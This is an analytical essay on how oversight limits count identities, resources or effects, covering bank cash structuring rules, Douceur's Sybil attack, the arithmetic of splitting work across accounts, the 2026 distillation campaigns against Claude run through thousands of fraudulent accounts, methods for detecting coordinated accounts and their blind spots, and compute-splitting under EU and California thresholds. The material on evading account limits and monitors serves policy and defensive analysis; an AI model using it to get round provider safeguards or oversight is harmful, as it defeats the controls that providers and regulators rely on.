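# Limits on identities and limits on effects in AI oversight

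## What a limit counts, and when splitting defeats it

Rules that limit the use or development of AI do so by counting something. A company that sells access to a model limits how many requests each account can make per hour. A government asks developers to report a model once its training exceeds a stated amount of computation, or restricts how many advanced chips a foreign buyer may import. A firm that runs AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own) blocks confidential files from leaving its network. These rules count quite different things, and the difference matters most when the party under the limit can get more identities, for example by opening a second account or registering another company.

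An identity-keyed limit keeps a separate count for each account, access token, session, company or agent instance. The usual example is an hourly quota per account. Because anyone with two accounts then has two quotas, operators often add an aggregation rule, which combines the counts of identities the operator has found to belong together. A resource-keyed limit counts a physical or computational input, such as chips, memory or training compute, regardless of who uses it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. An effect-keyed limit counts a change in the world, such as data leaving a network or money spent, regardless of who causes it.

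These kinds overlap. Compute and chips fall between identities and harms. A chip does no harm by itself, but large models need many chips, and a chip is much harder to duplicate than a company name. Counting chips therefore tracks harm more closely than counting companies does, though still imperfectly, since the same chips can train a weather model or something dangerous. A limit on a resource can also depend on identities. If a threshold on training compute applies to each model or developer separately, somebody must decide where one model or developer ends and the next begins.

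Splitting means dividing one activity among several identities or units so that each stays under its limit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the burden of a rule grows with the amount of activity and how much money or effort a new identity takes. The US rules on reporting cash, which are decades older than any rule about AI, illustrate both factors.

### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

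A bank in the United States must report any cash deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The rule is *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The transaction still goes ahead, but a depositor may want to avoid the record, which includes a name, an address and a taxpayer number and which investigators can search. Treasury set the $10,000 figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, gives the adjusted figure for 2023 as about $72,880.

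A $10,000 threshold on single transactions is easy to avoid, because someone can split $14,000 into two deposits of $7,000. Treasury responded in 1987 with an aggregation rule. As it stood in August 2026, the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they bring in more than $10,000, or take out more than $10,000, during one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count together, and a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day.

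Whether two cash payments count as one depends on what the financial institution knows. FinCEN considered an example in a published reply to an enquiry. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money transmitter on the same day, for a total of $14,000, with both sums going to the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the licensed company behind them knows about both.

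Aggregation covers only the transactions an institution knows are related, and only within a single business day. Splitting that escapes aggregation can still be a crime under a law Congress passed in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from structuring a transaction, or helping to structure one, to evade the report. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. Treasury's regulations repeat the ban in the eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*.

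FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, quotes a definition of structuring that covers any amount, any number of banks and any number of days, whether a person acts alone or with others. Only the person's purpose limits the definition. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday may be structuring or may just run a busy shop, and the manual tells banks to look at the account's history rather than assume structuring. Nobody can therefore avoid the offence by staying under a threshold, but each case requires an enquiry into intent.

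According to GAO, banks reported more than 900,000 suspected structuring activities in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Officials at many of the agencies GAO interviewed said that the reporting rule pushes criminals into behaviour that other methods then detect. On this account, the threshold works less by limiting transactions than by exposing people who try to stay below it, because their efforts leave a pattern. That seems plausible, though the officials regularly use the reports, and the count of suspected cases doesn't include splitting that the banks missed.

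The burden falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity that year. GAO found that law enforcement had opened only about 5.4 percent of the currency reports from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's search portal, though some agencies also read them on their own systems.

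Much of the banks' complaint concerns aggregation. A teller who takes in a small sum can't know whether the same person will bring more later that day. One large bank therefore records who hands over the cash from $500 upwards, other banks record it for every transaction, and three large banks read the rule differently and don't record it below $10,000. One bank described aggregated reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators told GAO that the largest reports may combine unrelated transactions. An aggregation rule can thus miss real links between transactions as well as create false ones.

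### The price of another identity

Now suppose a limit has neither an aggregation rule nor a criminal penalty behind it. Each identity may use an allowance *L*, and the identity cost *c* is the cost of obtaining one more working identity and keeping it until somebody detects it. A party that wants a total of *Q* needs about *Q*/*L* identities and pays about *cQ*/*L* for them. The limit therefore adds about *c*/*L* to the price of each unit but does not cap the total.

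If a service allows 1,000 requests per account and a new account costs $5 to set up, a million requests need 1,000 accounts, which cost $5,000, or half a cent per request. The limit won't stop anyone who values a request at more than half a cent above its ordinary price. Distillation, the training of one model on another model's outputs, needs outputs in bulk, so an account limit adds this kind of cost to it.

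Detection changes the sum by shortening the life of each account. Say that every request carries a chance *p* that the operator recognises the account as part of a split and closes it. The account gets to make its *k*-th request only if it has survived the *k* − 1 before it, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1). Adding these probabilities up to the allowance *L* gives the expected number of requests per account:

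(1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*) / *p*

With *L* = 1,000 and *c* = $5, a million requests then cost roughly the following.

| Chance of closure per request | Requests per account | Accounts needed | Total cost | Added price per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $5,000 | 0.5 cents |
| 0.1% | 632 | 1,580 | $7,900 | 0.8 cents |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | $50,000 | 5 cents |
| 10% | 10 | 100,000 | $500,000 | 50 cents |

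When detection is quick, the official allowance hardly matters to the splitter. At a 1 percent chance of closure, cutting the allowance from 1,000 requests to 500 raises the added price only from 5.00 cents to 5.03 cents, because few accounts last long enough to reach either limit. An honest customer, who has one account and keeps it, loses half their quota. With no detection, the same cut doubles the splitter's added price. So an operator who can improve detection should usually do that before tightening the allowance.

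The table makes the operator's position look better than it is because it holds *p* fixed. An adaptive optimizer, meaning a person, firm or AI system that observes a rule and searches for the easiest way to reach its goal under that rule, will look for behaviour that lowers *p*. Allowances that renew also help the splitter. If the 1,000 requests are a daily quota and an account survives for thirty days, $5 buys 30,000 requests, and the added price per request falls to a sixtieth of a cent.

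Linking accounts helps the operator. Suppose a splitter has 100 accounts, each worth $5, and the operator has a 1 percent chance per day of noticing each one. If the operator closes only the accounts it notices, the splitter loses an average of one account, or $5, a day. If noticing one account exposes all the others, the splitter has a 63 percent chance each day of losing all 100, an expected loss of about $317. The same rate of detection can therefore cost the splitter about sixty times as much, provided that the links are right. If they are wrong, customers who happen to share an office network or a payment card lose their accounts together.

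An operator can also raise *c* by making identities take time to establish. Treasury is considering a similar measure for cash. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department may raise the reporting thresholds and take into account how long a bank has known a customer. His stated purpose was to reduce the burden on community banks. But an allowance that grows with the age of the relationship also makes a new identity worth less than an old one, which hinders a splitter in a hurry, though a patient one can open accounts early and wait.

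### A test for any schedule of burdens

The arithmetic above concerns a fixed allowance. Many limits look different: a fee, a duty to report, a closer inspection, a delay. One test covers them all. Let *b*(*x*) be the burden that falls on a single identity for doing an amount *x*. Splitting cannot pay if, for every *x* and *y*,

*b*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *b*(*x*) + *b*(*y*)

The inequality means that doing the whole under one name is never worse than doing the parts under two. Mathematicians call a function that satisfies it subadditive. If the inequality holds for two parts, it holds for any number, because one can break off one part at a time.

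A threshold fails. Suppose a depositor would pay $500 to avoid having a cash report on file. Then *b*(14,000) is $500 and *b*(7,000) + *b*(7,000) is zero, so splitting the deposit saves $500. A flat charge of 1 percent passes because it comes to $140 whether or not the deposit is split. A rising charge fails. At 1 percent up to $10,000 and 2 percent above that, the whole sum costs $180, while the two halves together cost $140. A hard cap is the extreme case, since the burden above it is effectively infinite.

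Adding a fixed fee to a flat charge, say $20 per identity plus 1 percent, makes splitting more expensive. The charge on $14,000 is $160 for one identity and $180 for two with half each. But this creates an incentive to merge, since two people with $7,000 each save $20 by pretending to be one person. Only a charge strictly proportional to the amount removes both incentives.

If a second identity costs *c*, splitting in two pays only when *b*(*x* + *y*) exceeds *b*(*x*) + *b*(*y*) + *c*. A threshold with a $500 burden above it is safe from splitting if identities cost $500 or more. At $50 each, splitting pays for some amounts but not others. Someone with $14,000 needs one extra identity and comes out $450 ahead. Someone with $200,000 needs nineteen extra identities, for $950, and would do better to accept the report. This comparison assumes a report is equally unwelcome at any size, but for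 a money launderer a report of $200,000 is presumably much worse.

A penalty for splitting can rescue a rule that fails the test, as the structuring offence does for the cash threshold. Let *B* be the burden of the report, *a* the chance that somebody recognises the split, and *F* the additional penalty. A depositor bears *B* without splitting and *a*(*B* + *F*) on average with it, so splitting has no advantage once *F* is at least *B*(1 − *a*)/*a*. With a 10 percent chance of recognition, the penalty must be at least nine times the burden, or $4,500 in the example. With a 1 percent chance, it must be at least 99 times the burden. Prison can be a penalty of that size, but it only deters a person who fears it. If the splitter can lose only a throwaway account, *F* is zero and the splitter risks only *c*.

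A flat charge needs none of this, because the collector measures only what each identity does and doesn't need to know who is behind it or which identities belong together. A charge of a thousandth of a cent passes the test as well as a charge of ten dollars does, but neither bounds the total. A cap on everyone's combined total does bound it, and a new identity adds nothing to the allowance. But everyone then draws on the same pool, so one heavy user can exhaust it before the others arrive. The test also assumes that a party's total burden is the sum of its identities' burdens. In an auction, a bid under one name can change the price paid under another, so false-name bidding needs its own analysis.

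### Douceur's result

All of this takes the identity cost as given. In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research considered how high a system can push that cost if no authority issues the identities. His paper *The Sybil Attack* gave that name to one party posing as many in a system that assumes each identity is a separate party. He had in mind peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator and protect themselves by redundancy. A computer in such a network stores copies of a file with several strangers, expecting that they won't all fail or cheat at once. If one party is posing as all of those strangers, the extra copies give no protection.

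Douceur distinguishes an entity, the machine at the other end, from an identity, an abstract representation that persists from one message to the next, such as a cryptographic key. A computer on the network can observe only identities. His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can flood the network, and standard cryptography holds. His negative results are stronger because of these assumptions, since a real network is harder to defend.

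Without a trusted agency, a computer can test strangers itself or rely on other strangers to vouch for them.

A direct test is a task that two entities can manage but one can't. Douceur describes a task for each of three resources. For communication, the tester broadcasts a request and accepts only replies that arrive within a short interval. For storage, it sends each identity a large amount of unique data that can't be compressed, and later asks for excerpts. For computation, it sends a random value *y* and asks for values *x* and *z* such that hashing *x*, *y* and *z*, joined in that order, gives a binary result ending in *n* zeros. A hash function scrambles its input in a way nobody can reverse, so the solver can only try candidates, and each extra zero doubles the work. The tester checks the answer by computing the hash once.

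Participants in any such task have unequal resources. The task must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass ρ times and present ρ identities. A thousand times the computing power, for example, yields a thousand identities. In the terms used above, the identity cost can't exceed the resources of the poorest honest user. A resource test in effect turns a limit on identities into a limit on the resource, which remains as unequally distributed as before.

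An attacker can also reuse the same resource if the tester doesn't examine all identities at the same moment. It passes once, frees the resource and passes again under a new name, as often as it likes. Douceur considers this problem insurmountable for computing speed and bandwidth, which are available again as soon as a test ends. Storage is the exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that fails. But the task is designed to fill most of a machine's storage, which would leave honest participants little room for useful work. Douceur suggests using test data that is worth storing anyway.

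Vouching spreads the work of checking identities, because a computer accepts a newcomer if *q* identities it has already accepted vouch for it. Douceur shows that a group of attackers can still create unlimited identities if it has at least *q* members, or if its combined resources match those of *q* minimal machines plus one more for each member. The group first gets *q* identities accepted by passing the tests, and those then vouch for as many invented identities as the group wants.

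Even a lone attacker with the weakest possible machine can gain extra names unless all honest machines run their tests at the same time. The attacker divides the honest machines into groups of *q* and presents a different name to each group, one after the other. With 10,000 honest machines and *q* = 10, it gets 1,000 names, each vouched for by ten honest machines. A network that could tolerate a third of its identities being false can then tolerate only one dishonest machine in 3,000.

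Testing at the same time creates another problem, because an honest newcomer must satisfy many testers at once. The newcomer probably can't use the same storage for two testers, since every bit held for one is unavailable to the other. But it can use the same computation for all of them by chaining their puzzles together and finding one solution that answers each. Attackers could use the same trick to answer for several false names with one piece of work, but a tester can catch them by checking whether two supposedly separate solutions contain the same string.

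Douceur concludes that a system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants in the whole system. He calls these conditions unrealistic at large scale, which seems right. Without them, a system can't guarantee safety, but Douceur allows that the tests may still be worthwhile for a network that can tolerate some false identities. A quota can also work without certainty, as long as *c*/*L* is higher than the splitter will accept.

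The other option is to have an authority, and Douceur points out that many systems already rely on one implicitly. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that hand out those addresses. A change made elsewhere for unrelated reasons can remove that support. Douceur's example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses. Something similar has happened in cash reporting. Banks must verify who their customers are, which makes a false person fairly hard to create, but a company can also be a customer, and its name need not reveal who owns it. A federal register of owners would have helped banks connect companies with the same owner. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US businesses from disclosing their true owners. Banks must still add up the transactions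 that they know to be for one person, but when the customers are companies, they have to connect them by other means.

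## Account limits on AI services and the 2026 distillation campaigns

AI companies have much the same problem as those banks. They sell access to their models by the account, and they can tell little from an account about who controls it. The usual limit is a rate limit, which caps how fast an account can use the service.

Many services use the token-bucket algorithm for this. The service keeps an imaginary bucket of tokens for each account and takes one out for every request. If the bucket is empty, the request fails. The bucket's capacity sets the largest burst, and the rate at which it refills sets the long-run average. (These tokens are just counters. Elsewhere the word usually means the pieces of text that language models read and write.)

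In an example from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, the bucket holds 10 tokens and gains 2 per second. An account that has been idle can send ten requests at once and then one every half second. In *t* seconds it can send at most 10 + 2*t* requests, which is 130 in the first minute and 120 in each minute after that. A counter that resets every minute would be simpler, but a user could use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after, at double the intended rate.

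Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for Claude customers, describes limits on each organisation's requests, input text, output text and monthly spending. A customer can divide its use among workspaces with their own limits, but the organisation's total applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. A customer therefore can't increase its total allowance by creating more workspaces, but it can by registering a second organisation. A new organisation may start with a smaller allowance, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud.

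Anthropic says the limits are meant to distribute capacity fairly and reduce accidental overspending, and rate limits do both well. Suppose a programmer's faulty script sends the same request over and over. The bucket described above lets through only two requests a second, however fast the script runs, so other customers hardly notice. Anthropic's lowest standard tier also caps the bill at $500 for the month. The limits work here because nobody wants the extra requests and a faulty script doesn't open a second account to send more.

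### The campaigns against Claude

A developer who wants to distil somebody else's model wants the extra requests because it needs the model's answers to a large number of prompts to train a weaker "student" model. The student learns to imitate the answers and picks up some of the skill behind them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model can save much of the time and money the competitor spent.

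In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
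| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The resellers ran networks of accounts on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms that offer Claude, and they replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. At one request per account per minute, a network of that size would send 28.8 million requests in a day, more than the three campaigns sent in total. A per-account rate limit strict enough to hinder this would be too strict for honest customers.

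The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over 30 days. In late 2026 Anthropic's lowest standard tier allowed at least 1,000 requests a minute for each model, so an account could have sent 670 short requests in less than a minute. A cap low enough to stop the average account in these campaigns would also stop many ordinary customers.

But the average doesn't show that account limits forced the companies to spread their traffic across many accounts. They may have used many because Anthropic kept closing them, or because the resellers spread all their customers' traffic anyway. The average also doesn't describe a typical account. Anthropic puts the number of Moonshot's accounts in the hundreds, so its 3.4 million exchanges come to at least 3,400 per account. The other accounts average roughly 560.

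The distribution of requests per account would be more informative than the average. If many accounts stopped just short of an allowance, the allowance probably limited them. If they stopped at widely varying totals, bans are the more likely explanation. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a later campaign that relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 55 each. It also cites a provider's statement that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. The low average may therefore reflect quick bans more than small allowances.

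### How much distillation explains

OpenAI also accused Chinese firms of distilling its models, and Google reported a distillation campaign of 100,000 queries. An April 2026 White House memo, quoted in Lawfare, described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves.

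On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went much further in a joint advisory on distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and regard distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also think it likely that the Chinese government knew. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction.

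China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms.

Chen and Li also object that the agencies gave no evidence. The agencies do list the models they believe each company distilled, but an outsider can check little of this, and some of the dates don't fit. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they believe DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September.

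Chinese officials had already defended distillation in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, describes July talks in Chengdu where US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

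A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who also considers distillation "part of the reason".

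The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 are only about 1 percent of the total in Anthropic's report, but a small set of good answers can improve a model considerably. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 examples for further training of a large Alibaba model. At 670 exchanges per account, eight accounts could collect about 5,000 answers. Training the same model with and without the distilled data would be a better test, but the companies that could do this most easily have little reason to publish the result. For now, it seems safer to treat distillation as one factor among several, since a company training a student model still needs its own chips, data and engineers.

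Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. A company that spreads its requests over many accounts has so far mainly risked losing the accounts, whereas a depositor who splits up cash to avoid bank reporting rules risks prison.

### Counting accounts together

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at accounts in groups. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic also gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which would be harmless by itself but looks different when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Once Anthropic treats such a group as one customer, its limit on accounts becomes an aggregation rule. Unlike a bank, which adds up transactions it knows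 to be for one person, an AI company usually has to infer that the accounts are connected.

The companies keep their methods mostly secret, so it's hard to know how good these inferences are. Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tested some open methods in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. The study placed simulated campaigns of 50 accounts in real chat traffic and used only the content of the queries. Each campaign account sent about as many queries as a typical real one. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar queries caught campaigns based on public datasets in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with about 2 percent false alarms.

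One of these monitors flagged very few innocent accounts, but it found only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. That can still be enough to find the others. In the timing study, Khilar started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and searched for the rest using only when requests arrived and when answers finished.

The method relies on the fact that campaign software usually has a fixed number of workers, each of which waits for an answer before sending its next request. If eight workers share 40 accounts, the number of requests in progress stays close to eight, because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. Forty unrelated users who are each busy a fifth of the time also average eight requests in progress, but their total typically varies by two or three in either direction. The variance of the group's total, divided by the sum of the variances of the individual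 accounts, measures this difference. The ratio is about 1 for independent accounts and lower for accounts that take turns.

Khilar combined this ratio with other timing statistics and tested the combination on four kinds of account pool, among as many as 3,069 real accounts. Within 20 minutes, a randomly chosen account from the pool ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92 to 100 percent of the time. But one of the four pools belonged to an honest company spreading its work over several accounts.

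Detection was also easier in the query experiments than in real life, because campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts under observation. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. Monitoring still had some value when it failed, since campaigns that escaped every monitor gave the student model at most 42 percent of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did.

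Links between accounts can also help an AI service recognise people it has banned before. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes an account that logged in through the same proxies as a banned account farm. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so it didn't correspond to one person either. In another case, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

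### Mistakes, privacy and shared data

Honest accounts also form groups. Hundreds of students may work on the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar's experiments included groups of three or ten accounts that were only testing a model on a standard set of maths problems. These groups set off the monitor in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as distillation did.

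Better software can't fully solve this. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider will accept false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks. A test that catches the campaign with probability *d* must also flag the honest group with probability *d*, so it produces false alarms in at least a fraction π*d* of weeks. Therefore *d* can't exceed α/π. If the honest group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts a false alarm in one week out of a hundred, the provider will catch the campaign at most 5 percent of the time. To do better, it needs evidence that differs between the two groups, such as payment details.

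The provider that Khilar cites in the timing study says its false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If this is the rate per honest account, a service with ten million honest accounts could wrongly ban almost 10,000 of them.

A ban at least lets the customer know something is wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to SecureWorld, this can mean shallower reasoning or a different style, and the provider wouldn't tell the account holder, since a distiller who knew would switch accounts. An honest customer who was wrongly suspected would pay full price for worse answers and wouldn't know there was anything to appeal. This seems harder to justify than a ban, at least until providers can show how often they suspect honest customers.

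Grouping accounts also reduces customers' privacy, because the provider can't know in advance which accounts belong together and has to compare data on all of them. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods would also link two accounts that a journalist had good reasons to keep separate. Timing data reveals less than the text of the requests, but it still records when each customer was working. Some customers get stronger protection through zero data retention, which means the service doesn't store what they send. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide the content of its requests.

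Overseers can sometimes put off looking at identities. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes first measuring distortion in the total for each interval, and only then checking which accounts recur in the distorted intervals. This method suits manipulation that visibly shifts an overall result. It is less suited to distillation, because distillation may barely change a provider's totals and mainly affects another company's model.

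Each provider also sees only its own part of a campaign. According to the three agencies, the Chinese companies deliberately spread their work over several providers and platforms, so the agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their data. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. But as SecureWorld points out, competing AI companies have no established way to share data on the scale the agencies want, and the agencies do not specify who would convene such an effort or what legal protection participants would have. Sharing data would also spread mistakes, because a customer whom one company misjudges could lose access to several.

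Anthropic has also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. This makes a new identity harder to obtain, but it also makes access harder for students and small firms.

### Capping the total

A provider could avoid linking accounts by capping its service's total output, regardless of who requests it, but distillation is probably too small a share of the traffic for this to work well. The agencies describe distillation involving billions of tokens since late 2024. Chen and Li report that a single Tencent model handled 14.7 trillion tokens in one week on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models. Even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1 percent of that. If a provider of similar size cut its total output by a tenth, nearly all of the cut would fall on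 other customers.

Who would lose out depends on how the provider divided what was left. Equal shares per account would favour whoever has the most accounts, which brings back the original problem. If the provider served requests in order of arrival, software that can retry all night would have an advantage over people. If it raised the price, the customers who value an answer least would leave first, and distillers probably aren't among them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Somebody who needs an answer only once can't justify paying as much for it.

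A limit on one kind of output can be more precise than a limit on accounts. Distillers particularly want a model's step-by-step reasoning, because it can teach a student model how to approach a problem as well as what to answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the decline to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

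Anthropic can only count the distillation it recognises, so the real reduction may be smaller. Still, when a provider hides the reasoning from every account, opening more accounts doesn't get round the restriction, and the provider doesn't have to work out who is behind each one. But honest customers can't see the reasoning either, and some of them would have used it to check an answer or find out why an agent went wrong.

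## Compute thresholds and training split across accounts

A company that has collected another model's answers still needs a lot of computation to train on them. Laws in the European Union and California each set a threshold for training compute, and a developer whose model passes it takes on extra duties. Neither law forbids passing the threshold.

### What the two laws count

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, those that can carry out many different tasks. A model normally counts as general-purpose under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model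 matches the most advanced ones and poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

Providers estimate their own training compute. For many language models, it is about 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. The guidelines accept an error of 30 percent, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be slightly over.

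A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training begins. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute, but must supply evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each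 new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments.

| Provision | Trigger | What counts together |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | over 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | training of one model |
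| EU, systemic risk | over 10^25 FLOP | all training of one model by or for its provider |
| EU, modified model | a modification using over a third of the original's training compute | one outside company's work on one model |
| SB 53, frontier developer | over 10^26 operations | original training and later changes to one model |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | over $500 million in revenue the year before | the developer and its affiliates |
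| SB 53, incident report | a critical safety incident | one incident involving a frontier developer's model |

Most of these provisions apply to a model, but the revenue test applies to a group of companies, so a developer can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its research into a subsidiary that sells nothing. Revenue is still a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $100 million in sales stays in the lower tier, even if it trains the same model as a much larger company.

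The incident-reporting requirement binds only frontier developers, although it looks like a rule based on effects because most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations causes the same harm, the law encourages but does not require its developer to report it.

No rule in the table counts the combined computation of separate models. A developer could train twenty models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, using 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and each model would stay below both thresholds.

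Both laws now apply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's duties for these providers began in August 2025, and that the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, describes a recent amendment that postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendment did not delay the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. California's Attorney General enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

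### Where one model ends

When a compute threshold applies to each model separately, a developer has a reason to describe one model as two to stay under it. The European Commission guards against this by treating everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run begins, including changes after release, as work on the same model. Work that others do on the provider's behalf also counts, much as a bank must add up cash transactions by or for one person. If several organisations build a model for a consortium, the coordinator usually counts as the provider. A developer that merges existing models, or starts from one, must include the computation that went into them.

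The Commission is more lenient with an unconnected company that modifies somebody else's model. Such a company normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The purpose is to spare the many firms that adapt a model for their own customers, and the Commission says few modifications currently reach this threshold.

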